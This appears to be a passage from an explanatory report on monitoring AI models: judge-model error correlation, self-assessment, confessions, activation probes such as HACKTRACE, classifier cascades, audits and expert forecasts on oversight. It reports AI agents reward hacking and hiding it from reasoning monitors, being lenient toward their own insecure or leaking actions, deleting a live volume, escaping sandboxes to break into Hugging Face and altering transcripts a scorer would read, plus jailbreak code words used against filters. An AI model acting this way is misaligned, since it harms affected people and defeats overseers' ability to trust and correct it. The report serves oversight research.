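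Choosing a judge from another company made little difference on Helm. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Accuracy mattered at least as much on Helm, where agreement was 5 to 6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

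Models from different companies may also not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even though CAPA already corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

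These models are far weaker than current ones, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, which differ from judging an agent's actions. Karne's 2026 experiment is closer to supervision, and there too most pairs of monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Separate weights reduce shared errors, but a developer has to measure the reduction for each pair of models.

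### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect the marks one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They calculated similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models deserve better marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy.

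For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% correct and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Kim and colleagues show one way this can happen, using a judge that marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. Such a judge accepts the errors it shares, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates models more accurate than itself. A supervisor weaker than its agent could therefore miss the agent's mistakes and wrongly flag its better decisions.

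Differences between two models can also be useful when one trains the other. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models that specialized in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, 4.1 percentage points below the specialists. Training raised their accuracy by 7.4 points, making them more accurate than the specialists. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed most from the specialist's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their experiments proves that similarity is the cause. Proving it would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

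### The same work in a fresh conversation

The judge most similar to a model is the model itself. In Fleming and Daw's model of self-checking, a checker with exactly the same evidence and noise as the decider catches no errors, but a language model judging its own output can at least be given a new question or context.

The first experiments studied self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues attributed self-preference to familiarity, because models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. But a model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. To rule that out, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only how they present it.

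*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate work under different conditions. In the baseline condition, the user gave the model a piece of work in a new conversation, and the model rated it. In the "previous turn" condition, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the work and rated it within one reply.

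In one experiment, models rated their own repairs to real software, which either passed or failed the project's tests. In a new conversation, they ranked a passing repair above a failing one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn condition and 89% in the same-turn condition, so wrong rankings became roughly eight to eleven times as common. Ratings rose more for failing repairs, where a monitor is most needed, than for passing ones.

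In a second test, the researchers planted code comments with instructions to write something insecure, and kept only the cases where the model obeyed. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve the insecure changes when these appeared as their own work. In a simulation with confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

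Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference to how leniently it judged the code. In the coding tests, the leniency also largely disappeared when another model's work was presented as the judge's earlier reply. The leniency seems to require both that the model produced the work and that the work appears in the conversation as its own. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the leniency.

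The baseline judge had the same weights as the lenient one, so this experiment is evidence for separating context rather than weights. A developer can avoid most of this bias by copying the transcript and the proposed action into a new conversation. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation, which can reuse what the model has already computed. Zhang and colleagues use the follow-up format for Anthropic's self-assessment, although their question is mostly about the user's request and only partly about the model's own conduct.

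A fresh conversation would not remove errors that come from the weights, such as a tendency to assume that unfamiliar volumes are staging volumes. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and had few cases of a model doing something seriously harmful unprompted, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain.

The experiment also shows that testing a monitor on stored examples can greatly overstate how well a model will monitor its own work. One judge ranked 99% of pairs correctly when another model had written the repairs, even in the formats that made it lenient towards its own.

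### Confessions

Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, kept the follow-up question but changed the training. After the model answered, they asked it for a confession, a separate report on where its answer fell short of its instructions. The same weights produced the answer and the confession, but the confession's reward depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the answer's reward.

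Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a program that passes the tests, even by cheating, and another 1 if a grader judges its report about whether it cheated to be honest. If the grader catches 30% of false denials, a model that cheated earns 0.7 on average for a report denying it and 1 for a report admitting it. Even a weak grader can therefore make admission the better strategy, provided it rarely rejects true admissions. But a model that cheats and admits it earns a total of 2, the same as one that solves the problem and reports this accurately. The developer learns about the cheating, but the model has no incentive to stop.

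Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking this way. When its answers contained lies or left out shortcomings, it often admitted this in the confession, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method relies on honesty being easier for the model than a convincing cover-up. If the grader cannot recognise some kind of misconduct, training may reward confessions that omit it, which is an example of Christiano's informed oversight problem.

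A confession also cannot include a mistake the model has not noticed. Before the PocketOS volume disappeared, an honest agent could have reported that it had used a token from an unrelated file, but not that it was wrong about which volume was live. Khullar and colleagues point out that confessions, like their previous-turn condition, present the work as the model's own. Training for honesty might counteract the leniency, but they did not test a model trained to confess.

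Models may also know little about their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as misuse a tool or give in to pushback, then measured their behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. The models seemed to be using general knowledge about AI systems rather than knowledge of themselves.

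On the other hand, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models described themselves as more harmful after training made them more harmful, and as less harmful after further training corrected them. The effect was clear in models misaligned through trivia questions and weaker in those misaligned through code. Models may therefore be able to detect a large change in their general behaviour even if they cannot predict specific rates. Both studies concern general tendencies. A confession is easier in one respect, because the model can reread what it has just done.

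### When the verdict becomes a training signal

A developer who learns that a model is cheating will want to train it to stop, but this training may teach it to hide the cheating instead.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

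If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would fall from 89 to 80, so someone who counted only those would see a slight improvement, even though there were more hacks overall and about four times as many silent ones.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though only two runs were compared. The difference came from whether the evidence the monitor relied on was also a target of training, not from the monitor's weights.

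Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not always be enough. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalising a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated made the mention disappear from its reasoning too. Google's second run showed no such effect on the reasoning. The omission may have spread in the toy experiments because the penalty specifically targeted what the model said about its cheating.

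A penalty based on activations produced a more encouraging result. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write programs and revise them over up to three rounds of testing. The model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt, so they used prompts that permitted shortcuts. One prompt made passing the tests by any means the model's only goal and let it edit the tests.

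HACKTRACE reads the activations that the model computes while writing its code. In one version, a small classifier scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so it can still flag a brief shortcut in a long program. Jiang and colleagues trained the classifiers to recognise attempted cheating whether or not it worked. If they had labelled only successful cheating, a model that deleted one failing test and then failed another would have counted as honest, and the classifier would have learned to treat deleting tests as harmless.

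When combined with simple features of the finished files, HACKTRACE ranked a cheating attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time and added 8 milliseconds. HACKTRACE reads the model's activations as it writes the code. In this task, it outperformed probes that read activations later, after software asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and supplies the answer "Yes".

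Jiang and colleagues then subtracted a penalty based on HACKTRACE's score from the reward. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed, so the model did not simply learn to cheat with innocent-looking activations. That outcome might have been expected, since Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models evaded monitors under training pressure and in which disguised activations defeated defences that relied on activations.

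The result probably differs from that of Google's run partly because a model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, whereas HACKTRACE reads the activations that produce the shortcut. It may be harder for a model to learn to change those activations without changing its code. The monitor's broader coverage probably helped too. In Ward's experiment, the monitor detected only one kind of cheating, and penalising it moved the model to another. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on several kinds, including altered tests, memorised outputs and code that handles only the visible examples. A longer training run or a more capable model might still lead to a kind of cheating that the labels didn't cover.

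## Deployed supervisors, incidents, audits and expert opinion

HACKTRACE was one monitor watching one model write short programs. AI companies have to supervise live traffic from customers and their own staff. The systems they have described mostly combine internal and external monitors.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Activation probes form the first layer, which OpenAI numbers 0. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders follow, in that order.

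The order probably reflects how much computation each layer needs. A probe adds almost none, a reviewer has to process the whole text, and an investigation takes many steps. Later layers can also collect evidence that earlier ones lack. In a case like the PocketOS deletion, a probe would have only the activations of a model that apparently misclassified the volume as a test resource. A reviewer could detect that the access token came from an unrelated file. An investigative agent could look up the volume in the storage provider's records, if it had access to them. But that deletion took nine seconds, so these layers would have helped only if the command had been held until they finished. OpenAI says it aims to let responders intervene before an incident escalates, which suits misconduct that unfolds over hours.

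OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are real but include only those that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks have known answers but may be cruder than real ones. An audit of ordinary traffic can reveal what the monitors missed, unless the auditors' method misses the same things. Trying to defeat a monitor can expose a weakness but can't prove that the monitor has none.

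OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns different safeguards to different stages of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. It adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using a model, and protections against misuse when customers start using it. The most important supervisor therefore changes from stage to stage, and a gap at one stage may not exist at the next.

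### What a cascade costs

A cascade is a series of monitors in which each one passes only suspicious cases to the next. Let *c*₁ be the cost of screening one exchange between a user and the model, *c*₂ the cost of the second monitor, and *e* the share of exchanges that reach it. The average cost per exchange is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe several systems that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of them was a cascade of two separate classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second costs 1 per exchange, the total is

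*C* = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade uses less than half as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The screen accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so a more efficient second stage would save little.

Using an activation probe as the screen removes most of the remaining compute. If the probe used no compute and still passed 10% of the traffic to the second stage, the total would fall from 0.43 to 0.10. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger, eightfold reduction. If the second stage used as much compute as before, their probe passed on only about 5% of the traffic.

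Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first classifiers. The final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first screen in a cascade can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it sends flagged exchanges to a second monitor instead of refusing them. If the probe flags 5,000 of 100,000 exchanges and the system refuses 50, the other 4,950 flagged exchanges still get an answer.

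The second stage itself combines internal and external supervision by averaging the probe's score with that of a small separate classifier. A strong score from one can therefore outweigh a weaker opposing score from the other. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the average is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of harm.

### What a cascade misses

The compute a cascade uses is easier to calculate than its recall. Suppose the probe forwards 95% of harmful exchanges to the second stage, which catches 90% of those. The cascade then catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges. Even a perfect second stage could catch only 95%, because the separate classifier, despite having its own weights, cannot catch an exchange that the probe does not forward.

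The whole system therefore misses any harmful exchange that the internal probe fails to pass on. Karne's experiment suggests that the probe may miss harmful requests with softer wording, since such wording lowered the harm signal in the requests that the model went on to answer. Anthropic's design should reduce this problem because the threshold for passing an exchange on can be low and the probe keeps running while the model writes its reply. Chua and colleagues found that in some attacks the harm signal became strong only during the reply.

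The probe's training was not fully independent of the model it guarded, Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic trained the probe on labels from a classifier it had fine-tuned from that same model. A blind spot in Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore affect both the evidence the probe uses and the labels it learned from.

Anthropic nevertheless found that the probe and the separate classifier each catch things the other misses. This is compatible with Karne's finding that most pairs of monitors share more errors than expected by chance, because two monitors can share many errors and still differ on some cases. The setups also differ, since Karne's guards read only the prompt, while both of Anthropic's monitors follow the reply.

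In the same project, giving a classifier different evidence had a clear effect. The older classifiers evaluated inputs and outputs separately, and attackers had got past them by having the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that evaluated the output together with the request could detect such code words. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The counts are small, and the two systems protected different models.

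Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness. They had found five in 569,000 queries against the cascade without probes. At that earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would yield at most one weakness about half the time, so the results do not show that adding the probe made the system more robust. They do suggest that the final system uses much less compute without being noticeably weaker.

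The outcome also depends on who attacks the system. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most of the target questions. Participants in the bounty programme found none that drew fully detailed answers from the earlier cascade, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Google has put probes into production too. Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, cites a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues as an example of simple linear probes starting to be used in production. More advanced ways of reading a model's internals are still experimental.

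### Self-assessment on live conversations

Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation after responding. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a 1% false-positive rate, this self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of high-priority cases.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier. They equal recall only if that classifier is always right. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier finds 80 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of the 80, or about 62. It might catch all of the other 20 or none, so its real recall could be from 62% to 82%. If both methods tend to miss the same conversations, a figure near 62% is more likely. The scoring would also record a false positive whenever self-assessment caught a harmful conversation that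 the stronger classifier missed.

Claude's training makes this overlap more likely. 凤凰网 reports that the teacher model was Claude Mythos Preview and that a later stage of training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to the teacher's. If the classifier used for scoring judges conversations much as the teacher does, the 78% partly measures how well Claude learned to imitate the teacher.

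Some of the evidence does not depend on that classifier. Zhang and colleagues write that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These cases show that self-assessment can detect misuse that the other monitors miss, but not how much misuse goes undetected by all of them.

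Larger models were much better at assessing themselves. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. This is higher than the 78% for Fable 5, so the two tests presumably used different conversations. Recall barely fell in categories that Anthropic had removed from the training data, such as financial fraud. A probe trained for particular kinds of harm might not transfer as well to other kinds.

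All these tests concern users who misuse the model. Claude has little reason to protect a stranger running a scam, so the improvement with model size may not extend to its own misconduct. A more capable model would be better at recognising its misconduct, but also at making it sound harmless. Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient towards their own work even when they had no apparent motive to hide it.

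Self-assessment outputs only about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation. Anthropic's cascade adds only about 1%, though it covers a much narrower range of harms. Needing little extra computation is therefore no longer a decisive argument for using the model's own weights.

The same assessment was less useful when Anthropic used it to block conversations immediately. Attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from a block which wording to change. Anthropic therefore hides the flags from users and groups them by customer every night. A harmless customer with 50 conversations a day would average one false flag every two days, while a customer with 20 harmful conversations among 50 would get about 16 flags in a day. Grouping works less well when false alarms cluster, as they might for a security researcher whose ordinary work looks suspicious every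 day. A system that reports overnight also cannot prevent the first harm.

### Monitors that were not running

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in had it been running.

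Henry disagrees with the physicist Barak Shoshany, who said the incident showed that containment and monitoring are "disproven". Shoshany is right about those particular sandboxes, which were in place and did not hold. But the incident did not test the monitor, because nobody had switched it on. The monitoring failed for lack of coverage, and an activation probe would have been equally useless if left off.

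The estimate comes from OpenAI, the company responsible for the gap. Running its monitor on the stored transcripts shows when the monitor would have raised an alarm, but not how the staff on duty would have responded. OpenAI also chose the monitor for this comparison after the event, and may have improved it in the meantime.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the same kind of gap at Anthropic, which has some of the most thoroughly tested classifiers. UK AISI also had an incident, in which agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access among the changes the institute made before resuming such tests.

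These are failures of Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked. Trained refusal has an advantage here because it is present wherever the weights run, while guard models and probes need software to call them. But people who test dangerous abilities may deliberately use a model that does not refuse. They would then need some other supervisor when the model is most likely to do damage.

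The investigation afterwards relied partly on transcripts that the agents may have altered. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the agents had used. According to Henry, METR found that the agents expected a scorer to read these transcripts and looked into ways of faking, changing or erasing them. METR judged that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed.

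A monitor with its own weights and full authority is still not functionally isolated if the supervised agent can edit what the monitor reads. One remedy is to have ordinary software, outside the agents' reach, record every command as it happens. Another is to have the monitor read the agent's activations, which the agent cannot edit the way it can edit a file.

Nobody seems to have read the activations in this case. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. Their absence alone is weak evidence, but OpenAI also told METR that the main model was no longer available even to OpenAI's own researchers. Investigators can examine a model's internals only if the developer has kept the model or the relevant activations.

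It is unclear how much the activations would have revealed. Henry, who develops activation probes, accepts that they detect concepts, not intentions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing methods struggle with large models working on long tasks, as these agents were. Henry also cites Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's recall to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training.

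### Audits and safety cases

Reading a model's internals has changed the result of at least one audit. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put it in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. By Henry's account, it misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it said it suspected a test. The researchers then found directions in the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. Misconduct rose to 8 or 9% under some steering settings but was between 0 and 5% under most. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

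The audit based on behaviour alone was therefore too favourable. Still, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mainly reminded the model of its principles. Outside auditors could not have run the steering experiment without access to the weights.

Auditors can also examine a developer's reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It reasoned that doing so would require both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests showed that the model lacked at least one. The argument relies on comparing the model with employees, whom ordinary oversight has supposedly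 kept from causing severe harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges that comparison. Its six reviewers point to Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in 2012, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a single change passed the ordinary controls and reached a system where it could do great damage, much as the PocketOS command did. Nobody was hiding anything, so a monitor that looks for deception would find nothing in such cases, however well it reads a model's internals.

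The reviewers also could not determine what system DeepMind was describing, because the published case does not specify whether "AI model" includes tools and guardrails, which teams would use it, or which oversight mechanisms would apply to them. Without those details, nobody outside the company can judge how independent its supervisors are. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked from public documents, so some of the missing material may exist. Their review can identify gaps in the argument but does not measure how well any monitor works.

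They warn of circularity when AI helps to build its own oversight. In one scenario they describe, a current model weakens the safety infrastructure and leaves a flaw for a successor to exploit. This could be deliberate, or it could happen because staff come to rely on the model too much. Suppose an agent writes the training examples for a new monitor and leaves out a mistake that it does not recognise as one. A later agent with the same tendency makes the mistake, and the monitor misses it. The monitor has separate weights and may have full authority, but its training examples came from the kind of system it is supposed to check.

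METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with closer involvement from the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its argument about misaligned models with their limited ability to act covertly and turns to supervision later. Anthropic's confidence in supervision depends on the kind of misalignment. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be if the misalignment is unknown and affects the model's behaviour generally. The second case is also the hardest for self-assessment, because the judge would be misaligned too.

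The report includes Claude's review of a draft. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked whether the draft had misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. Claude could search far more internal material than most outside reviewers can, so it may have been well placed to find omissions. But Mythos 5 was one of the models being assessed, so the conflict remained even though the review disclosed it.

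Audits also have to establish who can act on a warning. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that one named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no publicly named role is responsible for withdrawing it. Someone may hold that power privately. Outsiders can check who observes and judges a company's models, but they can't check who has the authority to stop them until the company names that person.

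### What experts expect

An audit describes one company at one time. To find out how oversight may change, UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues combine these interviews with a literature review in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), and conclude that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

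The most useful of these properties is that models reason in readable text. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when the harm is obvious. Taylor describes methods that read a model's internals as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. This is more cautious than the small overhead and low refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade might suggest, largely because the purposes differ. Anthropic's probe looks for a few kinds of dangerous content that its developers can label in advance, while an auditor may need to discover a goal that nobody has thought of.

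The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken, and its conclusion depends more on their number than on any one of them. If there were five independent ways, each with a 30% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 83%. They are probably not independent, so that figure is probably too high, and losing one source of evidence would not end oversight. Still, a developer would be lucky to keep every source of evidence it relies on today.

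The experts disagreed on several points that affect where to put a supervisor. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists whether models will come to reason in internal states instead of text. If they do, a guard model will lose its best evidence, and tools that read activations will become more important. Those tools could also become less accurate if further training changes how a model represents concepts, which Taylor recommends measuring. The experts also disagreed on whether monitoring actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm, and whether models trained to be honest about their conduct, as with confessions, would stay honest outside training.

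Interviews are a reasonable way to collect knowledge that companies have not published. But 25 people who read the same papers may share the same mistakes, and their forecasts are not measurements. Taylor is less gloomy about the present. Taylor writes that developers can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad, but that problems the model is unaware of are much harder to find. Self-assessment and confessions would be least useful for finding problems of this second kind.

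The institute has since added measurements from its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes one model, GPT-6 Astra, as more capable than its predecessors but also better at avoiding monitoring. Such trends are a reason to distrust old figures for a monitor's recall, but they do not by themselves favour an internal or an external supervisor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

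UK AISI mainly recommends that developers use several kinds of monitoring and keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that models do not learn to manipulate them. A source kept out of training helps only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training. For example, a company that penalises cheating it finds in a model's written reasoning could keep an activation probe out of the model's training as a check, but the probe would be a poor check if the company had trained it on labels taken from that reasoning. Taylor would like researchers to find out which monitoring methods tend to fail together. Safety engineers call this tendency β, and nobody has yet measured it for these deployed systems.
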